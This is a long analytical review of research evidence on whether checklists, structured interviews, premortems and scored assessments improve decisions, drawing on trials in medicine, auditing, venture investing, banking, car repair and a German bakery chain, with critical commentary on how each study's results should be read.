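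Most other tests of bias checklists have also been disappointing. One randomised trial used four questions, known by the acronym SLOW, including what would follow if the opposite were true. It found no effect on accuracy, probably because a doctor prompted to consider other diagnoses still needs the knowledge to think of them. AHRQ concludes that content checklists look more promising, though the evidence is limited.

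Content checklists have a mixed record. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* describes an experiment in which trainee cardiologists made an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without. In another, a checklist for examining the heart raised trainee doctors' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could get more information while using it. A list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference when family doctors used it with real patients.

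A recent experiment also found no clear benefit from a checklist. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31 paediatricians to read ten children's heart traces with or without a ten-item list of signs linked to sudden cardiac death. Doctors with the list caught 72.5% of the dangerous traces, compared with 79% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had planned a study large enough to detect a gap of 15 percentage points, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

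*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a randomised experiment from 2021, found that a list of possible diagnoses helps only if it includes the correct one.

Checklists can also change which mistakes people make. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists to diagnose written cases were less likely to find a mental disorder that wasn't there, but more likely to miss one that was. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm, and the same is true when a checklist leads a company to refuse more investments. The therapists with checklists were also more confident, even though they were more likely to miss a disorder.

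Checklists don't always make people overconfident. In one study, 42 trainee family doctors in Rotterdam read nine heart traces unaided, then read them again a week later with either a bias checklist or a content checklist. They were not significantly more accurate the second time, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Practice may explain the closer match, since no group did the second reading without a checklist.

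### Structured interviews

The evidence for scored assessments is better, though it comes from hiring. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask as the conversation goes on. Researchers compare the two by their validity, the correlation between candidates' ratings and their later job performance.

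Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined the existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and estimated an average validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. These numbers are easier to interpret as a choice between two randomly chosen candidates. If ratings and performance follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the probability that the candidate with the higher rating is also the better worker is

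1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An interviewer would rank 64% of pairs correctly with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Structure therefore more than doubles the interviewer's advantage over chance, but even with it the interviewer would rank more than a third of the pairs wrongly.

The estimates depend on a correction for missing information. Employers observe the performance only of people they hired, most of whom had good ratings, and this narrow range makes the interview look less useful than it was. Earlier researchers corrected for this and arrived at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues argued that such corrections were often too large, but structured interviews still came out ahead in their revised estimates. Investment committees have the same problem, because they don't observe how the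 proposals they refuse would have performed. The size of the revision shows how much an estimate can depend on the way this gap is handled.

It is difficult to know which part of the structure produces the benefit. Employers who use structured interviews may also train their interviewers better, and they often add up the scores, whereas the Mediating Assessments Protocol leaves the final decision to judgement. Large employers, unlike most boards, also hire many people for similar jobs and can find out which ratings predict performance. A board that buys one company every few years can't learn much about its own ratings this way.

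### Rating a case by parts or as a whole

Experiments with auditors isolate one part of the protocol, the separate ratings, and their results are mixed. *Effects of Decomposition and Categorization on Fraud-Risk Assessments* (Favere-Marchesi, 2013) studied 60 audit managers. Some only sorted the warning signs into categories, while others broke the fraud judgement into separate assessments. The evidence concerned the attitude of the company's managers and their incentives and opportunities to commit fraud. When the managers' attitude suggested little risk, the auditors who made separate assessments responded more strongly to changes in incentives and opportunities. They also saw a greater need to change the audit plan and do more testing. Supporters of the protocol would hope for this result, because it suggests that a good impression of the managers had less influence on the rest of the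 judgement.

Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) asked some of their 101 experienced auditors to rate the likelihood of each risk separately from its magnitude, as auditing standards recommend, and asked the others to rate each risk as a whole. The auditors who made separate ratings were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes, but their judgements were more coherent, in that their overall ratings corresponded more closely to their likelihood ratings. In two further experiments, students who made separate ratings gave lower ratings to both the more serious risks and the lesser ones.

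The most plausible explanation for the conflict is that the researchers divided the judgement in different ways. Favere-Marchesi's auditors assessed different kinds of evidence, much as a board does when it rates a target company's hidden liabilities separately from its culture. Simon and his colleagues asked people to rate two properties of the same risk, its likelihood and its magnitude. They also found that separating the two reduced the influence of people's emotional reactions to serious risks. That could improve the ratings if the reactions were exaggerated, but it could also remove a useful sense of alarm, so coherent ratings are not necessarily accurate.

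These findings give a board some reason to rate separate bodies of evidence separately, but less reason to assume that every way of dividing a judgement into parts will make its members more careful.

### Premortems

In an experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) compared how people explain an event that has definitely happened with how they explain one that only might happen. People gave more reasons when the event was certain. Supporters of the premortem often claim that it makes people 30% better at correctly identifying why a plan might fail. The claim goes back to this experiment, which doesn't really support it because the researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they were correct.

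Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem, which Klein devised, or another method such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is too optimistic, as plans often are, but a technique that makes people doubt every plan will also make them doubt the good ones. A better test would include some plans that later succeeded and some that failed, and check whether the premortem reduced confidence more in the failures.

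Techniques related to the premortem have done well on tougher measures than mood. In one experiment that Fasolo and colleagues review, people who considered why their first view might be wrong were less swayed by an irrelevant starting figure when they evaluated employees' performance. In another, people made more accurate estimates when they produced several, each from a different perspective, and averaged them. Van Rinsum and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an aid forced auditors to think about the harm that could follow if they approved a client's accounts. The auditors became more willing to insist that the client write down obsolete stock, even though the client explicitly objected. None of these techniques is a premortem, but the results suggest that imagining failure can affect people's judgements as well as their mood.

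### From a prepared case to a board meeting

Experiments with prepared cases are good for detecting whether a checklist harms judgement, because all participants judge the same evidence and are randomly assigned to work with or without the checklist. Unlike most companies' records, these experiments also let researchers count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The audit results suggest that a checklist can make judgements worse.

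Laboratory experiments are less good at showing how much a checklist would help a board. Participants usually receive a closed file, whereas Lisa could go back to her colleagues with questions. The heart-examination checklist worked only when doctors could seek more information, so experiments with closed files may understate the benefit. Experiments may also overstate it, because participants have little reason to fake their answers. Wood's auditors spent about 26 minutes on the task with a checklist and 23 without it, and their bonuses did not depend on the verdict. A team recommending a factory it wants will probably complete a checklist less faithfully.

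The mix of cases is also artificial. Half of the traces in Costa-Orvay and colleagues' experiment were dangerous, while in ordinary screening nearly all would be harmless. A checklist that made doctors slightly more likely to suspect danger might look excellent in the experiment but overwhelm specialists with healthy children in practice.

Boards also decide as groups. Few experiments have studied group decisions, but results from audit teams are somewhat encouraging. Carpenter (2007) found that teams that discussed possible frauds together had fewer ideas overall but more good ones than their members had produced alone. Their ratings of the risk also rose, especially when there was a fraud, which is the reverse of what happened to Pincus's auditors. The mix of members may also matter, since McAllister, Blay and Kadous (2020) found that groups with a minority of very sceptical members thought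 of more possible frauds than groups with none, but groups with a sceptical majority did not.

Most of these participants were auditors, doctors or students, whose cases have answers that experts can check, such as whether a company committed fraud. Lisa's board would also have to decide how much risk to accept and what else to do with the money, and reasonable directors could disagree about both even if they agreed on all the facts. An experiment could test whether a checklist makes the directors' forecasts more accurate, but there is no correct answer against which to check their choice.

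## Field experiments in funds, banks and firms

Field experiments use real decisions, so participants have a stake in their answers. They are rare because most investment organisations prefer not to show outsiders how they choose. The closest to a field trial of a pre-decision checklist at such an organisation is probably an experiment at Village Capital, which invests in young companies and introduces them to other investors. In *Asking Better Questions*, Miller, Lall and colleagues (2023) added a few prompts to Village Capital's evaluation form and compared the investors who received them with those who did not.

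Village Capital took part because all-male teams made up 70% of its portfolio and it wanted to back more women. Earlier research on pitch competitions had found that investors tend to ask men about possible gains, such as how they plan to acquire customers, and women about possible losses or what they already have, such as how many active users. Miller and colleagues expected that prompting investors to ask every founder about both would make evaluations more equal.

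### Two prompts about growth and risk

The first stage covered 278 investors, 87 start-ups and 1,341 decisions, in eight programmes in Africa, India, Latin America and the Middle East. Of the investors, 198 were professionals, who typically met about three founders for half an hour each. The other 80 were "trainee investors", who were themselves founders in the programmes. (Village Capital has the founders in each programme score one another, and invests in the two companies with the highest scores.)

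After the meetings, investors rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed that they would start due diligence, the detailed investigation that precedes an investment. Village Capital then asked the control group, "What additional information would you want on this venture?" It asked the treated group two questions instead, one about what more they wanted to know about the company's potential to grow, and the other about what more they wanted to know about its plans for reducing risks. It told both groups that the founders would see their answers.

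This is about as short as a content checklist can be. Village Capital asked the questions, but the investors answered them themselves, and no approval depended on the answers.

Investors in the control group gave start-ups with a female founder an average of 3.7 out of 6, and all-male teams 4.1. Treated investors rated the two about equally. Miller and colleagues also adjusted for region, number of employees and funds already raised, and estimated the odds of a higher rating relative to an all-male team rated by a control investor:

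| | All-male team | Female founder |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Growth and risk prompts | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The change in the gap is statistically significant. Miller and colleagues attribute it mainly to investors questioning male founders harder. But in these estimates, men's odds fell by about the same proportion as women's rose, and the fall for men could easily be due to chance.

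The prompts changed what investors asked. With the same adjustments, the odds that an investor asked a start-up at least one question about risk were 2.2 times as high in the treated group as in the control group. For example, if control investors asked such a question 30% of the time, treated investors would ask one 49% of the time. (The text of the study gives an increase of 265%, which is a misreading of an odds ratio of 2.65 from a simpler model.) One founder ran a platform that connected handymen with work. A control investor asked him for a marketing plan, while a treated investor asked how the company would cope with delayed payments if it worked with the government.

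It is unsurprising that the treated group asked more about risk, because the researchers seem to have counted the questions investors wrote on the form, which had just prompted the treated group to write about risk. Many process measures are circular in this way. The more interesting prediction was that the prompts would make investors more consistent, so that they asked men and women about risk equally often. Control investors were 15% more likely to ask a start-up about risk if it had a female founder, but that difference was not significant, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show statistically that the prompts made questioning more consistent.

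So it is unclear how the prompts changed the ratings, especially since the rating for each company came before the prompts on the form. The prompts could have influenced a rating only if investors went back and changed it or had already completed the form for another company. Because assignment was random, it is still reasonable to attribute the smaller gap to the prompts, but the explanation based on more even-handed questions is mostly conjecture.

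### Prompts about progress, with money at stake

An investor who is willing to start due diligence may still not invest. In the second stage, 65 of the trainee investors scored 69 start-ups three more times over about three months. At the end, Village Capital invested $20,000 in each of the 16 winners, or $320,000 in all.

Both groups used Village Capital's standard scored assessment, which has eight categories, including team, product, market and business model. Treated investors also received the growth and risk prompts and scored each company on four new items: how much it had improved since the start of the programme in understanding its path to growth, following it, understanding its risks and reducing them. These four items made up a third of the treated investors' total score.

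The aim was to replace guesses about potential with evidence of achievement. Miller and colleagues cite research on a retailer where women were rated lower for leadership potential than men who performed equally well. Promoting people on current performance would have reduced the disparity. A start-up has little past performance to judge, but an investor who meets it repeatedly can at least see whether it has acted on advice.

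Village Capital converts each investor's scores into z-scores, by subtracting the investor's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes differences in harshness, so 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation above that investor's own average. The average z-scores were:

| Form | Founders | First scoring | Three later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All male | 0.12 | 0.07 |
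| Standard | Female founder | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| With new prompts and items | All male | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| With new prompts and items | Female founder | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The gap narrowed even in the control group, from 0.21 to 0.14. Village Capital's *Smarter Systems*, a report for other investors, credits the standard assessment. That may be why, but the investors had also got to know the companies better, and no group continued without the assessment. In the treated group the gap reversed, and female-founded companies finished 0.18 ahead.

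After adjusting for the first scores and the companies' characteristics, Miller and colleagues estimate that the new form shifted the gap by 0.31 in favour of female founders, which is just significant at the 5% level. They conclude that the effect was large enough to change who got funded, because second-placed companies, which received money, scored on average 0.33 more than third-placed companies, which did not. But the 0.31 combines a rise for female-founded companies with a fall for all-male ones. The estimated rise for female-founded companies was only about 0.15 and was not significant. Village Capital gives a more modest illustration, in which the average rise over the programme would move a company from fifth place to fourth. With only 16 investments, the researchers could not test directly whether the form changed who received money.

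The result may also partly reflect which start-ups were in each group. In the second stage, each start-up belonged to only one of the two groups, with 15 female-founded companies in the control group and 17 in the treated group. If the treated group happened to include a few unusually good ones, every investor who scored them would have favoured them, and the effect would be wrongly attributed to the new form. Adjusting for first scores reduces this risk. However, the reported margin of error accounts for similarities between one investor's decisions but not for several investors judging the same company, so it may be too narrow.

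It is also hard to tell whether the new form changed investors' thinking or only how the scores added up. The new items apparently counted towards scores in the treated group only, so if female founders did well on them, their totals would have risen even if investors' opinions on everything else had stayed the same. Among the original eight categories, the new form significantly improved the relative scores of female-founded companies in only two, the product and investors' prospects of eventually selling their stake.

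There is some evidence that treated investors paid more attention to progress. In interviews in one region, six of seven mentioned it, compared with two of nine control investors. Treated investors reported giving improvement a weight of 20.8%, and control investors 18.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The risk prompts seem to have mattered less at this stage. Control investors were already asking men and women about risk equally often, perhaps because Village Capital supplied them with due diligence questions.

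### Equal scores and good investments

Miller and colleagues measured the questions investors asked and the gap between two groups of founders. They did not measure returns, or whether the companies investors preferred did better than the others. Village Capital nevertheless says the new steps make evaluations more accurate.

This inference is plausible for the first stage. Village Capital had selected all the start-ups from 200 to 400 applicants for every ten places. At entry, those with female founders did not differ significantly from the others in staff, funds raised or Village Capital's score. If the companies were equally good, investors in the control group were biased against women and the prompts removed the bias.

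By the same reasoning, if the companies were still equally good at the second stage, three months later, a form that put women 0.18 ahead had introduced a bias in their favour. Alternatively, female-founded companies may have improved faster and deserved their higher scores. Miller and colleagues favour this explanation, but they had no independent measure of progress to test it.

Village Capital could try to settle it by following all 69 companies. An earlier study of its programmes found that founders' rankings of each other predicted which companies would later raise money. But fundraising would be a poor test here, because later investors may share the preference for male founders that the new form was meant to correct. Survival or sales would be better measures, although the $20,000 would give the winners a small advantage on both.

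Even if the new scores were more accurate, they came from an unusual arrangement in which the trainee investors in the second stage were competing for the same money as the companies they scored. A founder has little reason to be generous to a strong rival, whereas a member of a normal investment committee may be too generous to a project a colleague supports. The professionals in the first stage are a better guide to other funds, and the prompts had a similar effect on their ratings. Miller and colleagues also think the findings apply only to organisations that already use an evaluation framework and want to reduce the disparity. A fund that adopted the prompts reluctantly might benefit less from them.

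The trial's results still appear to be available only as a working paper. The latest version seems to be Miller's *Asking better questions* (2024), from February. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists register trials, was updated in October 2024 and lists only the World Bank's working paper.

### Choosing the weights first

Before the main trial, the researchers ran a simulation with 150 outside investors. The plan seems to be the one Miller (2020) preregistered in *Changing investors' evaluation practices*. Investors would read briefs on two real start-ups, in which the chief executive would be randomly given a man's or a woman's name and photograph. Some investors would decide how much weight to give the team, product, market and business model before reading about the companies, and the others would state their weights afterwards.

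The aim was to stop people adjusting their standards to suit a favourite. An investor who likes a founder with an impressive career and a weak product can decide, after the fact, that the team is what matters. An investor who has already given the product 40% of the weight can't do this as easily. The idea came from an experiment on hiring.

Some investors would also learn that a public fund that aims to increase founder diversity had invested in the company. Village Capital reports that this information made no difference to the scores, and that if any companies benefited, it was those led by men. It also says that changing the evaluation framework affected investors' interest in due diligence, but gives no figures. The simulation was too small to establish this effect, though it may well be real. Miller's plan called for 100 decisions about female-led companies to test the weighting, but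 she calculated that she would need 272 to detect an effect as large as the one in the hiring experiment, so she predicted only the direction of the result.

Accounts of the main trial disagree about whether the weighting was part of the treatment. Village Capital lists it as a third change to the form, and says that treated investors set their weights before each round. Miller and colleagues leave it out of the treatment, and say that they asked all the investors for their weights to measure how they had decided. If Village Capital is right, some of the effect in the second stage could come from setting the weights early. To be safe, a fund copying the trial would have to copy all three changes.

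### Credit scores in loan committees

A bank that lends to small businesses can learn much sooner than a venture fund whether it chose well, because borrowers start to repay or default within months. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, used this in a randomised trial with a bank in Colombia. Its loan officers collected information about applicants, much of it impressions that are hard to quantify. A committee then decided on each application, and could pass difficult cases to a more senior manager. In the trial, the bank gave committees a computer-generated credit score for only some applications.

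Committees that received scores were more productive and relied less on higher-level managers. The bank's lending also became more profitable. Profitability is the kind of outcome measure that the Village Capital trial lacked, but it does not cover applicants the bank refused.

Unlike a checklist, which only prompts questions, a credit score supplies an answer. But Paravisini and Schoar found that committee members also put in more effort, and reached more decisions, when they merely expected a score to become available. New information about the applicants cannot fully explain the improvement, since these members had not yet seen a score. Paravisini and Schoar interpret this as an effect on incentives, in which the prospect of a score gave members a reason to make better use of the information they already had.

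This may be the most useful finding for the design of checklists. A committee that expects an independent assessment may prepare better, much as board members might read a report more carefully if they had to write down their own ratings before seeing anyone else's. The trial suggests that expecting an assessment could help even when the assessment itself is fairly crude. An organisation could test this by telling some recommending teams in advance that an administrator will work through the checklist with them, and surprising the others with it. If the forewarned teams brought better proposals, part of the checklist's benefit would come from teams knowing that it will be used.

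Fewer referrals save the bank money because senior managers are expensive. But referral is also a safeguard, and a committee that trusts a score too much might settle cases it should have referred. The rise in profits suggests that this was not a serious problem at the bank. It could be serious where failures are rare and very costly, because a few good months would not reveal it. Similarly, the auditors' checklist may have made them slower to consult fraud specialists.

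### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, studied people deciding about their own proposals, whereas the committees in the trials above judged other people's. They randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and gave each group ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. They taught only one group to work like scientists, by setting out a theory of why their idea should succeed, deriving hypotheses from it and testing them rigorously. The founders in the other group followed their own instincts about how to use the same kind of material.

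Over about a year, the founders who had learned the scientific approach earned more revenue. They were also more likely to switch to a different idea, though not more likely to give up altogether. Most companies at this stage earn little or nothing, so the difference in revenue may depend on a few successes. In 2024, Camuffo and a larger group published a replication with 759 firms in four trials, which shows more clearly what founders did with their ideas. This time the training did make founders more likely to abandon an idea. Trained founders also tended to change course a few times, rather than never or many times.

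Abandoning more ideas is good only if most of them are bad. As with refused investments, nobody can see how an abandoned idea would have done. The researchers theorise that the scientific approach makes founders more precise, so that they pursue fewer bad ideas and keep good ones they would otherwise have dropped. Higher revenue in the first trial fits this theory, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the training made founders more doubtful about everything and this happened to help because most new business ideas are bad.

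An administrator could use a checklist in a similar way, asking a recommending team to state the assumptions behind its proposal and what evidence would show each one to be wrong. Lisa, the finance chief in the earlier example, could have asked her manufacturing colleagues what demand they expected in two years, and what figure would make them give up the plant. But asking such questions is much easier than learning to answer them well. The founders had ten sessions with instructors and months to run tests, while a team that first sees the questions on a form may just write down what is already in its plan.

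The founders also had different incentives from employees. They had chosen to join a training programme, and they didn't need anyone's approval for their plans. A founder who stopped after a test showed that customers didn't want the product saved her own time and money, whereas an employee whose test fails may lose a project, a budget and perhaps a promotion. The trials are therefore better evidence that people can learn to question their own plans than that an organisation can make them do so by adding a compulsory question.

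### A garage that gained a list and a bakery that lost two

The effects of compulsion are easier to study in routine work, where people repeat the same task many times a day and the results show up quickly in sales. Two trials in such settings reached opposite conclusions.

Jackson and Schneider (2015), in *Checklists and Worker Behavior*, gave car mechanics detailed checklists to complete when they inspected a vehicle, and monitored whether they used them. Revenue rose by about 20%. The mechanics would not use the lists without that monitoring, even though they were so valuable to the business. This is an unusually clear case of the problem of fidelity. A careful inspection takes effort, and most of the benefit from that effort goes to the owner, so a mechanic who is left alone may skip it. (Revenue is what the owner cares about, but it does not show whether the customers needed all the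 extra repairs.)

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, did the reverse and tested the removal of checklists. They worked with a German bakery chain that had 145 stores, annual revenue of more than €100 million and many checklists. Staff had to record when they took bread out of the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. The researchers asked workers and managers how useful each list was and how long it took. The chain then removed two of the worst-rated lists, the operational checklist and the daily protocol, from a randomly chosen half of its stores.

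Sales in those stores rose by 2.7%. Friebel and colleagues found no increase in wasted food or theft, and undercover shoppers scored the stores no lower than before. Customers' online reviews more often described the service as fast and the shops as clean. The freed time doesn't seem to explain the increase in sales, which was about as large in quiet hours as in busy ones. The improvement coincided with greater trust and commitment among the staff. The researchers think that staff had seen the lists as a sign that the company did not trust them.

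The effect varied greatly between stores. Before the trial, the researchers asked regional managers to predict whether removing the lists would help each store they supervised. The managers expected it to help about half of the stores. Sales rose by 5% in those stores, and removal had no effect in the others. Length of service, team size and other standard characteristics did not reliably predict which stores would gain, so the managers evidently knew something that the company's data did not capture. In explaining their predictions, they mentioned a lack of problems in the store about two-thirds of the time, and staff who would be glad to lose the lists about a third of the time.

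Staff reactions also varied with experience. Far fewer store managers left after the change. They had done much of the form-filling and probably needed it least. Unskilled workers without vocational training became more likely to leave, perhaps because they had relied on the lists for guidance.

The most plausible reason for the opposite results is that the lists gave the garage owner more new information than they gave the bakery chain. A garage owner cannot easily tell whether a mechanic has looked at the brakes, so the list revealed effort that the owner could not otherwise see. That effort was valuable because each item on the list could lead to a repair that the customer would pay for. A bakery chain can see its hourly sales and send in undercover shoppers, so a worker's own record of having smiled adds very little, and it also reduces goodwill.

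The researchers also chose the lists differently. The mechanics received one designed to be useful, while the bakeries lost two that their own staff had already identified as poor. The bakery trial therefore doesn't show that the average checklist does harm. After the trial, the chain abolished the operational checklist in every store because staff found it demeaning, but brought back the daily protocol, which helped them coordinate production. This was presumably sensible, though the trial couldn't confirm it because every treated store had lost both lists at once.

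Other experiments suggest that people differ in how much supervision they need. Friebel and colleagues cite a trial in a call centre where workers cheated less when the company said it was checking more calls, but some behaved well regardless. For people like that, a compulsory checklist has the drawbacks of monitoring and few of the benefits.

### From the shop floor to the boardroom

Neither routine list was fully a pre-decision checklist, because nobody had to approve or refuse a proposal. The mechanics' list comes closer, since an inspection ends in a recommendation to the customer. But a mechanic sees several cars a day and checks parts that are either worn or sound, whereas Lisa's company considers a new factory once every few years, and much of the case for it rests on forecasts that nobody can yet check.

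This difference also limits what a company could learn from its own trial. Friebel and colleagues describe their overall estimates as somewhat noisy even with 145 stores and continuous sales records, and a company has far fewer large investment decisions to study.

The findings about how people behave probably transfer better than the figures. The mechanics' behaviour suggests that people may not use a helpful checklist if nobody checks that they do, particularly when someone else gets the benefit. This applies strongly to a recommending team, which may lose its project by answering honestly. The administrator would therefore have to judge the team's answers as well as check that it had completed the checklist.

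The bakery trial points to the opposite risk. Investment committee members are usually experienced, like the store managers, and may resent questions that imply they can't be trusted. Several of Kahneman and colleagues' twelve questions could be read that way. A company could follow the bakery's method and ask the teams and the administrators which questions waste their time, then drop the least popular ones for a random half of proposals. The company would see whether reviews became quicker and teams more candid long before the investments paid off.

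However, popularity is a safer basis for choosing checklist questions about bread than about factories. A bakery that drops a useful question will probably notice within weeks, when waste rises or customers complain. But a question about a rare disaster looks like a waste of time in nearly every review, because the answer is nearly always reassuring. The people who complete the checklist would probably vote to remove it, and it might take years to find out whether they were right.

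## Surveys and records of past investment decisions

A company that doesn't want to wait years for the results of a trial can look back at investments it has already made. Some researchers have surveyed managers about past decisions. Others have obtained the scores reviewers gave to proposals at the time and checked what became of the proposals.

Surveys and records cover many more large decisions than the trials do, but they are easy to misread because scores can predict success without improving anyone's choices. For instance, a loan officer's written scores might predict defaults very well even if he would have made the same loans without writing anything down. To show that the scores helped, a researcher would have to know which loans he would have made without them, and records rarely contain that.

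### The McKinsey survey

Kahneman and colleagues cited a McKinsey survey on the value of reducing bias when they recommended their twelve questions. Lovallo and Sibony had described the survey a year earlier in *The case for behavioral strategy*, published in McKinsey Quarterly. In a separate survey of 2,207 executives, only 28% said their company's strategic decisions were generally good, and 60% thought bad decisions were about as common as good ones.

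In the main survey, managers reported how far they had applied 17 practices to each of 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years, including new products, acquisitions and large capital spending. Eight practices concerned the amount and detail of the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model. The other nine concerned the process, such as discussing the main uncertainties, or views that contradicted the senior leader's. No administrator put questions about these practices to a recommending team, and the results do not separate companies that required the practices from those where managers chose them.

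After adjusting for industry, region and company size, Lovallo and Sibony found that process explained six times as much of the variation in outcomes as analysis did. Return on investment was 6.9 percentage points higher for decisions in the top quarter for process than for those in the bottom quarter, while the equivalent gap for analysis was 5.3 points.

A factor of six sounds like a reason to stop building financial models, but the gaps in returns are much closer together. Both results could be true because good process and good analysis usually went together. When two causes overlap, a regression may credit each one only with what the other cannot account for. Suppose process and analysis have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and correlation c with each other. The share of the variance that process alone explains is

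(r₁ − c·r₂)² / (1 − c²)

and swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the share for analysis. If r₁ and r₂ stand in the same proportion as the two gaps in returns, 6.9 to 5.3, and c is zero, process explains 1.7 times as much as analysis. If c is 0.52, it explains about six times as much. This is only an illustration, since the two comparisons may have used different measures of success, but it shows how overlap can turn a modest advantage into an impressive ratio.

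A more serious problem is that managers described the process after they knew the result, which can distort their memories, as explained earlier. Even a modest distortion could make the process appear to matter when it didn't. Suppose that process had no effect on returns, and that returns had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If managers' ratings of the process rose by 0.3 standard deviations for every standard deviation of extra return, the quarter of decisions with the highest process ratings would appear to earn about 7 points more than the quarter with the lowest.

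Memory could also explain part of the advantage of process over analysis. Managers can check whether the team built a financial model by looking for the file. They rely more on impressions to judge whether people seriously discussed views that contradicted the boss, so knowing how the investment turned out can more easily influence that answer.

Even perfect memories would not rule out that good managers simply did both things well, and the comparison of returns covers only approved proposals.

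In 2011, Kahneman and colleagues made the finding sound stronger by writing that organisations that worked at reducing bias achieved returns up to seven percentage points higher. The survey had recorded managers' reports of nine practices but had not measured whether anyone had reduced bias. The 2011 version also left out that detailed analysis was associated with nearly as large a gap in returns. The 2010 article had already used some causal language, claiming that moving from the bottom quarter to the top "improved" a company's return.

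McKinsey Quarterly advises companies to build the practices into their formal approval procedures, so that executives don't use them only when they feel unsure. This is sensible advice, but the survey doesn't test it. The same article warns that it is very easy to stage a perfunctory debate to justify a decision the chief executive has already made. Making debate compulsory might lead to more debates of this kind.

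*Does Decision Process Matter?* (Dean and Sharfman, 1996) dealt with the memory problem better by following 52 decisions in 24 companies over time. Managers who collected information and used analytical techniques made more effective decisions, while those who relied on political tactics made less effective ones. Dean and Sharfman allowed for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision.

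This study is better evidence than the McKinsey survey that careful process comes before good results and is not just something successful managers remember. However, it is small, and better-run companies may still have had both careful process and good results. It also gives little support to the factor of six, because much of the careful process that Dean and Sharfman measured is what McKinsey counted as analysis.

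### What a venture fund's scores predicted

Scores written down at the time of a decision don't depend on memory. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses such scores from a Chicago fund that invests in very young companies in the US Midwest. Between 2015 and 2021 the fund considered 8,815 proposals, examined 366 in depth and invested in 114.

The fund scored each of the 366 companies on its team, market, product and "exit", which covered the chances of raising more money and of eventually selling the company. Each score was a sum of smaller ratings. The team score, for example, included the founders' skills, experience and passion for the business. The fund used the same four headings for every company it examined in depth, but the four scores, together with the source of the proposal and the company's earlier funding, explained only 11% of the variation in its decisions.

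Jang and Kaplan then looked up how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024. These are the results without the companies that the fund turned down for being in the wrong region:

| | Not scored | Scored but refused | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 5,041 | 244 | 114 |
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
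| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Unsuccessful | 56% | 32% | 26% |

("Unsuccessful" means that nobody had bought the company and it had not raised money since 2020, so a profitable company that needed no more investors would count.)

The fund clearly had some ability to recognise promising companies, but the table is weak evidence that the scores gave it that ability. Much of the selection happened before scoring, when the fund decided which companies to examine. The companies it examined and refused were far more likely to raise $1 million than those it had not examined. The examination itself might have helped them a little. Jang and Kaplan cite British research in which companies did better after a fund investigated them in detail, even if the fund then refused them, perhaps because founders learn from answering the questions.

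The difference between funded and refused companies is also hard to interpret, because the money itself may have helped the funded ones. Jang and Kaplan think selection explains most of the difference, since the first investments averaged only $110,000 and the fund gave little help with running the business. This is reasonable, but the fund did try to help its companies find later investors, and later investment is the outcome measured. The funded companies' lower failure rate could be due to chance.

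The individual scores are more informative. Jang and Kaplan ranked the companies on each score and divided them into fifths. The next table shows how many percentage points a company's chances rose when it moved up from one fifth to the next on one score and its other scores stayed the same. The figures are also adjusted for industry, timing and earlier funding. An asterisk marks figures significant at the 5% level.

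| Score | Fund invested | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million | Raised at least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 3.9 | 4.0* | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Market | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Product | 6.1* | 1.3 | 3.5* | 3.0* |
| Exit | 4.3* | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

The team score predicted whether a company would raise its first million, while the product score predicted larger amounts. The market score significantly predicted only the largest amounts, those of at least $50 million. Jang and Kaplan conclude that the fund gave too much weight to the team, a tendency other researchers have found among venture capitalists.

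I'm not sure the results strongly support this. The team score significantly influenced the fund's choices only before the adjustment for industry and timing. On its own, it was about as closely correlated with raising $10 million as the product score was (0.148 and 0.152). Exit looks like a clearer case of misplaced weight, because it influenced the fund's choices even after the adjustment but did not significantly predict any of these outcomes. All these relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.15 explains about 2% of the variance.

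A simple rule of picking companies that ranked in the top two fifths on both product and market might have done slightly better than the fund. These companies were 22 percentage points more likely than other scored companies to raise $10 million, or 28 points after the full adjustment. Jang and Kaplan calculate that their chance of doing so was higher than the 32% for companies the fund chose. But they tested several combinations of scores on the same companies, so the best combination would probably do less well on new ones.

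The amount a company later raises is also an imperfect measure of how good an investment it was. The fund refused some companies because they were too expensive, and these were unusually likely to raise large sums later. The fund may still have been right to refuse them, since a good company can be a bad investment at too high a price. Conversely, the fund earned almost 70 times its money on a company that had raised less than $1 million, which counted as a disappointment by the study's main measure.

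Jang and Kaplan cite a 2014 study by Kerr and others that found no relationship between a successful fund's scores at the time of investment and how the investments turned out. One possible reason is the narrow range of scores among funded companies, a problem that also affects studies of job interviews.

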